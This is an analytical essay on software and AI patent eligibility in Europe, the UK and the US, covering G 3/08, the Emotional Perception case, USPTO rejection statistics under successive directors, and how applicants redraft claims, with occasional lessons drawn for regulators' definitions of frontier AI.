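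The Enlarged Board turned down the referral in opinion G 3/08 (European Patent Office, 2011). A president may refer a question only if two boards have given different decisions. According to the Kluwer Patent Blog, the Enlarged Board did find two plainly contradictory decisions on whether a claim to a program stored on a disc or other carrier should fare better than a claim to the program itself. But it called this a legitimate development of the case law and ruled the question inadmissible.

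The procedure was designed to catch two boards that disagree at the same time. It was poor at catching a large shift made in small steps, because each new decision could pass as a refinement of the last. A regulator that gradually reinterprets an AI definition through guidance and individual rulings may be equally hard to challenge.

Under G 3/08, renaming a program, for example as a sequence of computer-executable instructions, does not avoid the exclusion, as xEPC's *Exclusion of computer programs under Article 52(2) and (3) EPC* notes. Claiming the same program on a storage medium avoids the exclusion, but the applicant must still show an inventive step.

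End Software Patents' *EPO EBoA referral G3-08* also quotes the board as writing that when judges reach the limits of what they can develop, "it is time for the legislator to take over". An earlier attempt at legislation had failed in 2005, when the European Parliament voted down a directive on computer-implemented inventions by 648 votes to 14 after years of lobbying from both sides. Europe therefore shares the fourth pattern from the US record, in which the legislature does not fix the text.

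### The UK's reading

The UK Court of Appeal rejected the "any hardware" approach in *Aerotel* (October 2006), which combined two cases. Aerotel had patented a telephone system for prepaid calls that used an additional exchange. Neal Macrossan had applied to patent an online service that asked customers questions and produced the documents needed to form a company. Lord Justice Jacob set out four steps:

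1. Work out what the claim covers.
2. Identify what it actually contributes.
3. Ask whether that contribution falls solely within excluded matter.
4. Check whether the contribution is technical.

Aerotel's patent survived because its system was a new arrangement of equipment. Macrossan's application failed because he had contributed only a way of doing business and a program to carry it out. At the EPO, his computer would have counted as an invention, and the application would probably have failed for lack of an inventive step instead.

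A few weeks later, in *Duns Licensing*, an EPO board called the UK's approach "not consistent with a good-faith interpretation" of the convention. It objected that the UK test included novelty in deciding whether something is an invention, although the convention makes them separate requirements.

In *Symbian* (2008), the Court of Appeal kept to its position. Programs on a phone share libraries of functions and can find a function quickly by its number, but updating a library may change the numbers and make programs fail. Symbian had devised a way to avoid this. The court allowed the claim because the device itself worked better, but it declined to adopt the EPO's approach while the boards' reasoning was unsettled and the Enlarged Board had not ruled.

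The disagreement mattered because most patents in force in the UK come from the EPO. CIPA, the institute for UK patent attorneys, warned the Supreme Court in 2025 that if the two readings moved further apart, the UKIPO could refuse a patent for an invention when the EPO would grant one covering the UK.

### The Emotional Perception case

Emotional Perception AI applied in 2019 to patent a system that recommends music and other media files. The system compares tracks by how people would describe them and by measurable properties such as tempo and tone. Training adjusts an artificial neural network until tracks with similar descriptions also come out as similar on the measurable properties. The trained network can recommend tracks likely to produce a similar emotional response.

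The UKIPO's hearing officer, Phil Thorpe, refused the application in June 2022. According to the patent firm Keltie, he accepted that using the network to recommend files overcame the objection that the invention was a mathematical method, but held that it was a computer program as such. The High Court reversed him in November 2023. Sir Anthony Mann held that a neural network is not a computer program and that the claims would not be excluded even if it were, according to Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability* (2026). The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in July 2024. The hearing officer and both courts applied the Aerotel test. According to CIPA, the UKIPO rewrote its guidance to examiners after each court's decision.

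Much of the argument was about what a computer is. The Court of Appeal had defined it as "a machine which processes information", and treated the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as its program. CIPA objected that a basic oven also processes information, since it compares the temperature inside with the temperature the cook has set. The applicant wanted to limit "computer" to devices with a central processor that carries out a sequence of instructions.

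On 11 February 2026 the UK Supreme Court rejected both definitions. According to its official summary, *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the applicant's definition would tie the treaty to the kind of computer common now and leave out analogue and quantum machines. The Court held that a program is a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data, and that a neural network is a program. A definition of frontier AI carries the same two risks: it could be so broad that it covers ovens or so narrow that it covers only current designs.

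The applicant still won. The Court dropped steps two to four of Aerotel and adopted the "any hardware" approach because the Enlarged Board had firmly endorsed it in G 1/19. A neural network has to run on some kind of hardware, and the claims also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device, so the claims were not for a program "as such". The Court kept the UK's own test for inventive step, *Pozzoli*, which compares the inventive idea with what a skilled person already knew. It sent the application back to the hearing officer without carrying out the intermediate step, because no UK tribunal had ever applied that step and the parties had not argued it.

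### The same application, refused again

D Young & Co's *Navigating the post-Aerotel landscape* (2026) describes a UKIPO report of 27 March in which the examiner tried the intermediate step in two ways. The examiner first removed the non-technical features and compared what was left with earlier technology. The examiner then started again, found the differences from earlier technology first, and asked which of them were technical. The examiner found no inventive step either way.

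A further report in May reached the same conclusion. GJE's *Emotional Perception* (2026) lists what remained after the filter: a processor able to run and train neural networks, a memory, a communications network and a connected device that can play files. The filter removed the network's design, its training and the better recommendations. An earlier patent document already showed the remaining hardware.

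Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception and the limits of technical character at the UKIPO*, an account by patent attorneys who watched the hearing in August, shows how hard it was to decide what counts as technical. The company argued that its training objective was technical because it related people's perceptions to measurable features of the files. Officials asked whether the same method would be technical if a bank used it to decide on loans. If it would not, whether a network counts as technical depends on what it is used for, and two identical networks could be treated differently.

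The UKIPO refused the application for lack of inventive step on 1 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit regarding the patentability of AI*). The company's lawyer complained of "archaic thinking" (World IP Review, *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'*, 2026). In just over four years the company had lost, won, lost, won and lost again on this application. The Supreme Court's new test changed the reason for refusal but not the outcome.

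This is good evidence that moving a filter from one test to another can leave the filtering in place, but it comes from one application, and the new test has helped other applicants. FLIR, which makes marine sensors, had applied to patent an on-screen dial that shows only the relevant part of its scale. A delay stops the display flickering when a reading hovers near the edge. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026) reports that the examiner filtered out nearly every feature of the dial as mere presentation of information. The hearing officer restored most of them, including the delay, because a steady display distracts the sailor less and so makes the vessel safer. Three stayed out, including an animated transition that was only visually appealing. The hearing officer sent the case back for a proper assessment of inventive step, so FLIR does not yet have a patent either.

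Moving the filter also gives the UKIPO more work. It has often refused to search applications that it considered excluded, a shortcut that also appealed to US examiners in the 1960s. Tufty the Cat expects fewer such refusals now, because the office will nearly always need to find the closest earlier technology before it can reject a claim.

### Is Europe more predictable?

CIPA argues that the EPO's approach is more stable than the UK's. Because almost everything passes the first hurdle, the EPO does not have to decide again what a "program for a computer" is whenever a new technology arrives. It can then ask whether a neural network or quantum computer solves a technical problem in a new and inventive way, as it would for anything else. On this view, the UK's test caused the reversals in Emotional Perception.

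Mathys & Squire's *After Emotional Perception* (2026) found much the same pattern in past decisions at the European and UK patent offices. Inventions that control industrial equipment or process physical measurements usually succeeded, while business systems and tools that give people information for making decisions usually failed. The UK Supreme Court expected little change in what is patentable, and nobody had shown it a case that would have come out differently.

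A barrister writing on NIPC Law disagrees and thinks many past cases would have gone the other way under the new approach. Both views could be right, because an application can get past the exclusion that once stopped it and still fail to become a patent, as Emotional Perception's did.

Some lawyers did predict how that case would end. Tufty the Cat wrote in February that the invention would probably fail once the office separated out its technical features, and GJE expected a second refusal after the May report. But a commenter on the blog post thought the training method was technical and probably not obvious, and the Marks & Clerk attorneys declined to predict the outcome. Similar inventions from one company have also had different results. Mathys & Squire describes how Landmark Graphics mostly succeeded in 2018 with applications on computer models of underground rock, then lost in 2023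 with a geological model that ranged from planetary scale down to individual pores.

The case that Europe is more predictable rests on selected decisions and lawyers' experience. Measuring predictability would require grant and refusal rates for the same inventions filed at the EPO, the UKIPO and the US office.

The best evidence for the European system may be the cases whose outcomes stayed the same when its reasoning changed. In 2000 the EPO refused the pension system, which US courts would probably have accepted at the time under the State Street test and rejected after 2014 under Alice. The EPO went through a similar change of theory but never accepted pure business methods, probably partly because a written list of exclusions names them.

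The list has helped less with software, because the outcome now depends on whether a feature is "technical". The convention implies this requirement without stating it, and the Enlarged Board has deliberately left the word undefined so that it can cover new fields. Although European lawmakers named what they wanted to exclude, their examiners still apply an undefined term, much as US judges do with "abstract idea". The EU AI Act's compute figure is far more precise than "as such", but it only creates a presumption, so disputes could likewise move to the vaguer words around it.

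## What patent office data show when the rules or the leadership change

USPTO examiners decide patent eligibility far more often than judges do, and their records let researchers measure what happened when a court changed the test or a new director took over.

Researchers have treated several of these changes as natural experiments, in which they compare cases affected by an outside event with unaffected cases, almost as if somebody had run a trial. They usually measure the share of office actions that include an eligibility rejection. An office action is the letter in which an examiner rejects or allows an applicant's claims.

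### The jump after Alice

In *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), USPTO economists Toole and Pairolero estimated how much the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling changed examiners' decisions. They compared 33 technology classes in which patents had ended up in court over the abstract-idea exception with 382 classes that had no eligibility cases in the courts, such as jewellery and brushes. If examiners had become stricter for some general reason, rejections would have risen in both groups, so they subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first.

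In the economists' raw data, 21.1% of first office actions in the affected classes included a Section 101 rejection before Alice and 28.3% did afterwards, a rise of 7.2 percentage points. In the other classes the rate rose 0.8 points, from 5.4% to 6.2%. The rise in the affected classes was therefore about 6.5 points larger, which is 31% of their starting rate. The economists also estimate 31% with a model that follows the two groups month by month to December 2015.

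Applicants began rewording their claims after Alice, which could have hidden some of the effect. Toole and Pairolero therefore used only applications filed before the ruling, and only the first office action on each, before the applicant had much chance to respond. They also found that rejections for lack of novelty, obviousness or unclear drafting had not jumped at the same time, which is good evidence that the ruling caused the rise. The main drawback of the design is that the pool of old applications kept shrinking, and by December 2015 it supplied only about 45% of the office's first-action rejections.

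The affected group is also very broad, because the economists drew it from patents that reached court. It includes elevators and drilling equipment alongside finance. Chien and Wu (2018), in *Decoding Patentable Subject Matter*, used 4.4 million office actions from 2008 to mid-2017 to look more closely at the units that examine business methods and related software. In those units, the share of office actions with an eligibility rejection rose from 25% to 81% in the month after Alice. It stayed above 75% in almost every month until their usable data ended in early 2017. One e-commerce unit raised eligibility in 253 of 256 office actions.

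Outside the affected fields, the share stayed below 15%. The differences between units have also lasted. Patently-O (2023), a patent law blog, found that about 9% of final rejections in 2023 included an eligibility rejection. The figure was more than 90% in the finance and insurance units and almost zero in about half of the office's units. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to what a particular applicant will face.

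The average can also hide a large change in a small field. Dennis Crouch, the law professor who runs Patently-O, wrote software that searches the text of office actions for eligibility rejections, and he checked samples by hand. His *Sixteen Years of §101* (2026), which covers 2010 to early 2026, found essentially no change in the rate of eligibility rejections after the Mayo ruling of 2012. Chien and Wu, however, found that the rate for medical diagnostic claims rose from 7% to 32% in the month after Mayo and later reached 64%. Both findings are probably right, since diagnostics are a small part of the office's work.

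### How far examiners differ

Applicants also care whether the answer depends on which examiner gets the file. To measure this, Toole and Pairolero calculated the share of each examiner's first office actions that included an eligibility rejection, then the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of those shares within each technology class and half-year.

Suppose four examiners in a class each handle ten applications, and together they reject ten of the forty as ineligible. If two examiners reject two applications each and the other two reject three each, their rejection rates are 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. Each rate is 5 points from the 25% average, so the variance is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. If two examiners instead reject none and the other two reject five each, the average is still 25%, but the variance is 0.0625, which is 25 times as large. In the second case, whether an application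 is rejected depends heavily on which examiner handles it.

In the affected classes the variance averaged 0.091 before Alice and 0.123 afterwards. Toole and Pairolero estimated that it had risen 26% relative to the other classes by December 2015. Because variance is based on squared distances, a 26% rise means that the typical distance between an examiner and the average grew by about 12%. That distance was already about 30 percentage points before Alice, so examiners also disagreed a lot under the old test.

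Part of the increase may be arithmetic, because examiners who reject almost nothing have little room to differ from each other, and that room grows as the average rejection rate approaches 50%. The economists adjusted for the variation within each examiner's own decisions, which should correct some of this problem but probably not all.

### New instructions in 2018 and 2019

In April 2018, after the Berkheimer ruling, the USPTO told examiners that they needed evidence before calling a claim's elements routine. Toole and Pairolero found that this memo reduced the chance of a first-action eligibility rejection in the affected classes by about 1.6 percentage points. Variation between examiners also began to fall. The USPTO's *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), a summary of the study, reports a similar drop in the unaffected classes, so software data alone would have wrongly suggested that the memo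 caused it.

Andrei Iancu, then the director, went much further in January 2019. Examiners had been comparing claims with those in earlier court cases, as Federal Circuit judges do. Iancu told them to stop and gave them a short list of what counts as an abstract idea: mathematical concepts, mental processes, and certain ways of organising human activity, such as commercial deals. A claim to something on the list could now pass at the first step if it put the idea to practical use. The office also trained examiners in the new procedure and gave them worked examples.

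The effect was over seven times that of the 2018 memo. Toole and Pairolero estimate that the chance of an eligibility rejection in the affected classes fell by 11.6 percentage points on average and was 25% lower after a year. The spread between examiners fell by 44%. Crouch's chart has an almost vertical drop at the same date. In the business-method units, the share of rejections that included eligibility fell to about 50%, from about 90% since Alice.

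In January 2019, Iancu rewrote an internal instruction and thereby changed what the words "abstract idea" excluded in practice for hundreds of thousands of applications. No court had changed the law, and Crouch points out that Supreme Court precedent did not require any of Iancu's changes. He also reversed most of the effect of a unanimous Supreme Court ruling, at least until an owner had to defend the patent in court.

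### A rise with no new instructions

Eligibility rejections started rising again in 2021, while the 2019 guidance was still in force. Crouch checked whether applicants had filed more applications in the fields that attract these rejections, and they had not.

Three weeks later, Crouch (2026) reported in *Revisiting Sixteen Years of §101 After a Data Correction* that the rise was larger than he had first found. His text-recognition software had been failing on the longest office actions, and the USPTO's bulk data had left out a substantial number of rejections. After the correction, the share of rejections that raised eligibility reached about 15.5% by mid-2025, not far below its peak before the 2019 guidance. The figures before 2019 hardly changed, so he still finds a jump after Alice and a fall in 2019.

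His figure for the business-method units may also be too low. He put it in the high 50s before his correction, but the 2023 count found eligibility cited in more than 90% of final rejections from the finance units. Final rejections are a narrower category, but the gap is very wide.

Crouch tentatively attributes this to a change in leadership. Iancu had been pushing rejections down, and Kathi Vidal, director under the next administration, supported closer scrutiny of eligibility. Other explanations also fit. For example, examiners could have gradually become stricter about what counts as a practical use, and his data cannot separate that from the effect of new leadership.

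Whatever the cause, this is the clearest case of drift in the patent record, because examiners went most of the way back to their old behaviour over about four years while the statute, the Supreme Court's test and the office's written instructions stayed the same. An AI regulator's staff could drift in the same way without any new guidance or rulings.

### The DeepMind claim

John Squires became USPTO director in September 2025 and made patent eligibility his first priority. He pursued it through *Ex parte Desjardins*, a case about training AI models.

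A model that has learned one task and then trains on another tends to lose the first skill, because the new training overwrites the internal values, called parameters, on which the first skill relied. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied to patent a remedy. Rosa (2025), in *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters Patent Eligibility For AI-related Inventions*, reproduces the main claim, which has two stages:

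1. A computer estimates how important each parameter is to the first task. The measure is roughly the probability that the parameter's current value is correct, given the data used in the first round of training.
2. The computer trains the model on the second task, with a penalty for changes that depends on those importance scores. It can freely change a parameter that hardly matters to the first task, but it will change a crucial one only if the gain on the new task outweighs the penalty.

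The examiner had rejected the claims as obvious. In March 2025, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB) agreed and added an eligibility rejection. It compared the claim to the number conversion in Benson, treating both as mathematical algorithms running on ordinary computer parts. On 8 August, before Squires arrived, the office set up a special panel to review that decision (USPTO, 2025).

Squires wrote the panel's decision, issued on 26 September, eight days after his confirmation. He withdrew the eligibility rejection because the application explained how the method improved the model itself. The model could learn tasks in succession without losing earlier ones, it needed less storage, and the system became simpler. He told examiners and Board panels not to assess claims "at such a high level of generality".

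The two rulings on this claim differ mainly in how detailed a summary of it they rest on. The claim resembles the one in *Benson* if it is summed up as "adjusting numbers by calculation", but "a way to stop a model forgetting" is closer to *Enfish*, where the Federal Circuit accepted a better way of organising a database as patent-eligible. Squires relied on *Enfish*. DeepMind still did not get its patent from this decision because, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out, the panel left the obviousness rejection in place.

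Several instructions to examiners came out around the same time. According to Holland & Knight's *Top Section 101 Patent Eligibility Stories of 2025* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Charles Kim reminded examiners in August 2025, before the Desjardins decision, that a step nobody could practically perform in their head is probably not a "mental process". In November the office made Desjardins precedential, so it binds the Board. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *More Than Math*, takes this to mean that examiners must follow the decision's reasoning too.

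In December, Squires issued two memos encouraging applicants to answer eligibility rejections with sworn evidence, such as an engineer's statement that the claimed method makes a computer work better. A day later, Kim (2025) told examiners in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* that the office would add Desjardins to their manual.

The invitation to submit evidence had little early effect. Crouch (2026) searched several hundred declarations filed by applicants and found only seven that dealt with eligibility. By February, none of the seven applications had been allowed, though most were still waiting for the examiner's reply.

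### Why appeals moved and examiners hardly did

Board judges responded to Squires within weeks. A July 2026 survey by Michael Borella, a patent attorney, and Walter DeGroft, a law student, covered all 977 of the 2025 appeals in which the Board ruled on an examiner's eligibility rejection under the Alice test. The Board upheld the rejection in 829 of them, or 84.9%, down from between 87% and 91% in the previous four years. The rate was 88.3% in the first three quarters of 2025 and 75.4% in the last quarter.

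A separate count that Crouch reported in January, in *PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires*, shows the same shift. The Board reversed between 8% and 12% of eligibility rejections for most of 2024 and early 2025, then 18% in October and 29% in November.

The judges who stayed on the Board changed how they voted. After seven months, Crouch compared each judge with that judge's own earlier record and found that the average reversal rate per judge had risen from 11.0% to 22.3%. This accounts for the whole shift in the Board's overall rate, so the departure of some judges during the year does not explain it. In a December case about an AI business method, a Board panel wrote that "we follow the Director's guidance", according to the law firm Fish & Richardson.

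Examiners reacted much less. In the corrected data, which run to 15 May 2026, their eligibility rejections fell under Squires and the acting director before him, but only slightly compared with the rise since 2019. The decline may have begun before Squires took office, so we can't attribute all of it to him.

Part of this is probably because there are far fewer judges than examiners. The Board had 201 judges in 2025, according to the PTAB, while the office had 8,516 examiners that March, according to the law firm Sughrue Mion (2025). Examiners mailed over 650,000 rejections in 2025. If about 15% of them raised eligibility, the Board reviewed roughly one eligibility rejection in a hundred, or about one a year for every nine examiners. Few examiners would therefore have learned about the new policy from losing a case of their own. Board judges decide appeals all the time and know that the director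 can set up a panel to overturn their decisions.

Crouch gives more weight to the kind of instruction examiners receive. Iancu gave them a new procedure with categories, examples and training, and their behaviour changed at once. Squires has mostly used speeches, Board decisions and memos about evidence. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that the December memos on declarations "do not change existing guidance". Crouch concludes that training and guidance change what examiners do more than rulings or speeches do, and he calls the comparison between the two directors the cleanest natural experiment available.

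The Alice episode fits his conclusion, since Michelle Lee, then running the office, pushed examiners to apply the ruling immediately. The 2018 memo fits less well, because it was guidance but changed examiners' behavior only slightly. The content of an instruction therefore seems to matter as well as its form. The 2019 guidance changed the questions examiners had to answer on every application, whereas the 2018 memo called for better support for one of the answers.

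The rise after 2021 is harder to reconcile with Crouch's view. If examiners became stricter because Vidal was less sympathetic to applicants than Iancu, then a director's attitude can influence them without new guidance, though more slowly. The small decline under Squires could then be the start of a larger one, but eight months of data are too few to tell.

The decline may also be larger in the field that Desjardins deals with. In the technology centre that handles computer architecture and much of AI, the Board upheld 48.3% of eligibility rejections in the last quarter of 2025, after years between 75% and 86%. In the centre that includes business methods, it still upheld 86.8%. Examiners could likewise have changed how they treat machine-learning claims in particular, and Crouch's office-wide chart would barely show it, as happened with medical diagnostics after Mayo.

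Crouch's conclusion is still the best reading of the evidence for a large office, but it may not apply well to AI regulators. They will classify a few dozen models, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of applications the USPTO examines. With so few cases, the head of an agency could look at each one, and a speech or a single published decision might change how the staff apply a definition.

### What the counts cannot show

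Applicants can amend and try again after a rejection, so the rejection rate can change without an equal change in the number of patents granted. Chien and Wu found that eligibility featured in the last office action of about 85% of abandoned business-method applications, but they caution that people abandon applications for many reasons. They could not work out how many more patents the office would have granted without Alice.

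Crouch's series also lacks a comparison group. Toole and Pairolero could subtract the changes in jewellery and brushes, but a chart of the whole office shows only that rejections changed at about the same time as something else. This hardly affects the findings for the sudden movements of 2014 and 2019, which they confirmed with a better design, but it makes it hard to tell what caused the slow rise after 2021 and the small recent decline.

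Appeals are also a selected group, because applicants decide which rejections to fight based on how they rate their chances. There were 977 appeals in 2025, the most in the five years of the survey; the previous high was 708. If applicants with stronger claims had started appealing, the Board would have reversed more rejections without becoming more lenient. But that can't be the main reason for the change within a few weeks of Desjardins, because these applicants had filed their appeals long before.

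None of these studies can show whether any particular rejection was right, because an undefined term gives researchers no correct answer to compare with the examiner's. When the spread between examiners falls, they agree more often, but they could be agreeing on the wrong answer. Some scholars use the next level of review as the standard. Datzov and Rantanen (2025), in *Predicting Patent Subject Matter Eligibility*, argue from reversal rates that trial courts and the patent office overwhelmingly decide eligibility correctly.

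That argument is only as reliable as the reviewer. The Board's judges reversed about 11% of eligibility rejections before Squires arrived and about 22% afterwards, under the same statute. Judged by the Board's decisions, examiners' error rate would have doubled in the autumn of 2025, even though examiners were doing much the same as before.

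## How patent applicants rewrote their claims

Software patent applicants have responded to rejections and court rulings by rewording later applications, mainly in four ways. They recast a method as a machine, as a stored program, or as an improvement to the computer itself, or they write the title and description so that the patent office sends the application to a more lenient examining unit.

Some rewording changes only the form of a claim and leaves competitors as restricted as before. Other rewording narrows the claim, which frees competitors to use other versions of the idea, as the Supreme Court wanted. Asking who would still infringe the new claim distinguishes the two. AI law has a similar distinction between describing a training run differently and training a smaller model.

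### One fraud check, four claims

Suppose an online shop wants to catch thieves who try many stolen cards from one computer. For each new payment, the shop finds earlier payments from the same internet address, lists the cards used, and refuses the payment if the list has more than three. An attorney could claim this method in four ways.

| Form | The claim | Who would infringe |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A method of checking an online card payment, comprising: finding earlier payments from the same internet address; listing their card numbers; and refusing the payment if the list has more than three. | Anyone who carries out the steps, even with pen and paper |
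| Machine | A system comprising a processor, a memory and a network connection, in which the processor performs those three steps. | Anyone who makes, sells or uses a computer set up to do this |
| Stored program | A storage medium holding instructions that make a processor perform those three steps. | Anyone who makes or sells copies of the program |
| Improved computer | A method of counting cards, in which a computer keeps a row of 64 bits for each internet address, converts each card number to a position from 1 to 64, sets the bit there to 1, and counts the 1s instead of searching past payments. | Only people who count cards in this way |

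The first three claims cover the same fraud check. The machine version excludes only clerks who do the check by hand, and they were never serious competitors. The last claim is much narrower, because a shop can run the same check without infringing by searching its past payments. It describes an engineering tradeoff. The row takes up only eight bytes however many payments arrive, but two cards are sometimes assigned the same position. With four cards this happens about 9% of the time, and the computer then counts too few cards and lets the payment through.

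The Federal Circuit's *CyberSource Corporation v. Retail Decisions, Inc.* (2011) dealt with a method much like the first one. The patent was aimed at sales of downloads, where the shop has no delivery address to check. Its method collected other transactions from the same internet address, built a "map" of card numbers from them, and used the map to decide whether a payment was valid. The patent office re-examined the patent and allowed amended claims in 2008. Three years later, the court held that the method was a mental process and so an abstract idea.

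Judge Timothy Dyk found that a person could do each step by reading the records, writing down a list, and noticing that many different cards had come from one address. CyberSource's own sample map was a list of four transactions, and its chief executive had admitted that before the company had software, staff "could see just by looking" that more than half of its orders were fraudulent. The company argued that the method would be impossible without the internet, but Dyk answered that the internet was only the source of the data. The shop's rule about three cards is more specific than anything in CyberSource's claim, but it probably wouldn't help, since a person could count the cards. The Supreme Court rejected Benson's number conversion even though it was also a specific procedure.

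Attorneys call the stored-program version a Beauregard claim, after a 1995 Federal Circuit case. IPBiz's *CyberSource* (2011) quotes the court's definition of it as a claim to a medium, such as a disk, that holds instructions for a process. Apart from eligibility, the form had a commercial purpose, because a claim to the disk covers the rival company that sells it, while the customer who runs the program is usually the one who infringes a method claim.

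CyberSource also had a claim of this kind, and argued that a disk is a manufactured article, which Section 101 expressly allows. The trial judge replied that "simply appending" a storage medium to an ineligible process was not enough, and the appeal judges agreed. According to Mondaq (2011), they said that whatever category the wording invokes, "we look to the underlying invention". That invention was a way of detecting fraud, and Patent Baristas quotes the judges' conclusion that they would treat the disk claim as a process claim "despite its Beauregard claim format".

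Claiming a programmed computer as a machine worked for longer. In the 1990s the Federal Circuit held that programming a general-purpose computer creates a new machine, and in *State Street* it upheld a fund-accounting patent claimed this way. The Supreme Court ended the tactic for ordinary computers in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice's system claims listed "a handful of generic computer components" set up to carry out the same idea as its method claims, so the Court held that the two were no different in substance. It reasoned that eligibility would otherwise depend on "the draftsman's art". Alice had already conceded that its stored-program claims would stand or fall with its method claims.

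Applicants could still claim an improvement to the computer itself. Justia's summary of *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank Int'l* (2014) notes that Alice's claims did not "purport to improve the functioning of the computer itself". Applicants responded by emphasizing such improvements, and in 2016 the Federal Circuit accepted Enfish's database on this ground. *Parsing the Impact of Alice and the PEG* (Chien, Halkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that a week later the patent office told examiners that an improvement in computer technology can show that a claim is unlike earlier abstract ideas.

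The 64-bit claim has a fair chance under Enfish because it changes how the computer stores and counts. An examiner might still call it mathematics, or find it obvious because programmers have long used rows of bits for counting. The claim also has to state the improvement, as the Columbia ruling showed.

### Choosing the examining unit

The patent office sorts applications by subject and sends each one to a specialised group of examiners called an art unit. Some units raise eligibility objections much more often than others. In 2017, IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* described how attorneys try to keep applications out of class 705, the business-method class, and Technology Center 3600, the group of units that examines it. They emphasise technical features in the title, the abstract and the first claim, using terms such as "data structures" or "artificial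 intelligence".

The shop could title its application "Preventing payment fraud in online stores" or "Compact index of network addresses". The first title would steer the application towards the e-commerce examiners and the second towards the database or network examiners, even if the claims were identical.

Cryptography inventions can go either to an e-commerce unit or to units for security software. Kesan and Wang (2020), in *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office*, found that after the office issued its Alice guidance in December 2014, pending applications in the e-commerce unit became about 35 times more likely to fail to overcome a first eligibility rejection, compared with about three times more likely in the security units. The inventions in the two places differ, but the gap is large enough to give applicants whose inventions could plausibly go to either a reason to aim for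 the security units.

Commenters on the IPWatchdog article openly discussed steering applications away from Technology Center 3600. One, writing as Night Writer, said his firm did everything it could to avoid the centre and that none of his own applications had gone there since Alice. Another, Mark Nowotarski, said the chief patent counsel of a large credit card company was confident that its outside attorneys knew how to avoid it, but when Nowotarski checked, the patent office was still classifying the company's applications as business methods. He advised attorneys to read the unit number on the filing receipt and, if it was a bad one, to consider redrafting and refiling.

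Steering of this kind changes a claim's form but not its scope. IPWatchdog adds that it could make patents less informative, because attorneys have a reason to hide what an invention is for.

### Did applicants learn to draw fewer rejections?

Kesan and Wang tried to measure how well applicants adapted. Using 4.48 million office actions from 2012 to 2016, they compared business methods, bioinformatics and software with a group of manufacturing units, where eligibility rejections were very rare. They then split the office actions issued after Alice by when the applicant had filed. Only applicants who filed after the ruling could have drafted with it in mind, so if better drafting helped, their applications should have drawn fewer rejections.

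Kesan and Wang conclude that the average business-method applicant learned from the Alice ruling. For applications already on file, the ruling multiplied the odds of an eligibility rejection by about 4.6, which would raise a 25% chance of rejection to about 60%. For applications filed after the ruling, the odds were about a third lower than the trend in manufacturing would predict.

Bioinformatics applicants, who use computers to analyse biological data, had much less success. Their odds of rejection rose 4.9-fold for pending applications and 3.9-fold for new ones. Among applications that had already drawn one eligibility rejection, the odds of another in the final decision rose about thirteenfold for both pending and new applications, although the figure for new ones rests on only 705 decisions. Many of these inventions find links between genes and disease, which courts often treat as laws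 of nature, so rewording the claims can do little to help.

The result for business methods is less solid than it looks because Kesan and Wang counted everything in Technology Center 3600 as a business method, including vehicles, buildings and farm machinery. The finance and e-commerce units supplied only about 22% of the centre's office actions. In e-commerce, the odds of rejection rose about twentyfold for both old and new applications. In finance, they rose about fiftyfold for old applications and nearly thirtyfold for new ones. Chien and Wu's separate count likewise showed no lasting fall in those units.

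The centre's average may therefore have improved for a reason unrelated to drafting. The data end in December 2016 and include only the new applications that examiners had reached by then. If the vehicle and building units reached their new applications sooner than the finance units did, the average would fall even if applicants had not changed how they wrote their claims.

In e-commerce, Alice made applications that were already pending about 21 times more likely to fail to overcome a first eligibility rejection, and new applications about 13 times more likely. The smaller increase for new applications suggests that drafting with Alice in mind helped applicants somewhat, but that most of the difficulty remained.

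### Where the business-method filings went

Managing IP's *US business method patent applications fall 52.4% after Alice* reported in 2015 that applications in class 705 had roughly halved. Applicants may have given up or filed the same inventions under other headings. Publication delays may also explain part of the fall, because the office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so many filed after Alice were not yet public.

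Examination delay certainly distorts some of Kesan and Wang's figures. They report that monthly filings fell by 79% in e-commerce and 86% in healthcare business methods, but they warn in footnotes that these counts omit applications no examiner had yet acted on. Their other count, from the office's public records, is more believable. Between the ruling and the end of 2016, filings in Technology Center 3600 ran 8.6% below the earlier average, while filings of every kind ran 10.6% below it. By that measure, filings fell no more in the centre than in the rest of the office, although filings in class 705, which is part of the centre, could still have fallen sharply.

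Chien and colleagues found no noticeable decline in software or medical diagnostics applications, either in number or as a share of the total. If class 705 did shrink substantially while software as a whole did not, applicants probably moved many of their inventions to other classes instead of abandoning them.

Rejection rates in neighbouring units are consistent with applicants having sent payment and marketing inventions there. In computer networks, 18% of post-Alice office actions on applications filed before the ruling included an eligibility rejection, compared with 26.5% for applications filed after it. In cryptography and security software, the share rose from 18% to 24%. Examiners becoming stricter would also have produced this pattern, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

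Chien and colleagues also tested whether large companies gained from steering at the expense of small ones. Attorneys can buy software that predicts which unit will get an application, but small firms may not be able to afford it. If large firms were avoiding the difficult units and small firms could not, small firms' share of applications in those units should have risen. That share, which can be tracked because small applicants pay reduced fees, stayed roughly steady from 2010 to 2018.

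The steady share is good evidence against a widening gap between large and small applicants, but we can infer little from it about how common steering was. Chien and colleagues could not observe who used the software, and the share would also have stayed steady if small firms steered as much as large ones. Small firms could have done so, because changing a title costs nothing and attorneys were sharing the advice for free in blog comments.

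### Longer patents and narrower claims

Attorneys also say that Alice made them write more, but descriptions were already growing well before the decision. In *The Expanding Patent Document*, Crouch examined 7.6 million applications published between 2005 and early 2025 and found that descriptions had nearly doubled in length, from about 7,600 words to over 13,000. He had expected a sudden change around 2014 or 2015, when attorneys began adding technical detail to show that an invention was more than an idea, but the growth was smooth. The average number of claims peaked around 2005 and has fallen since.

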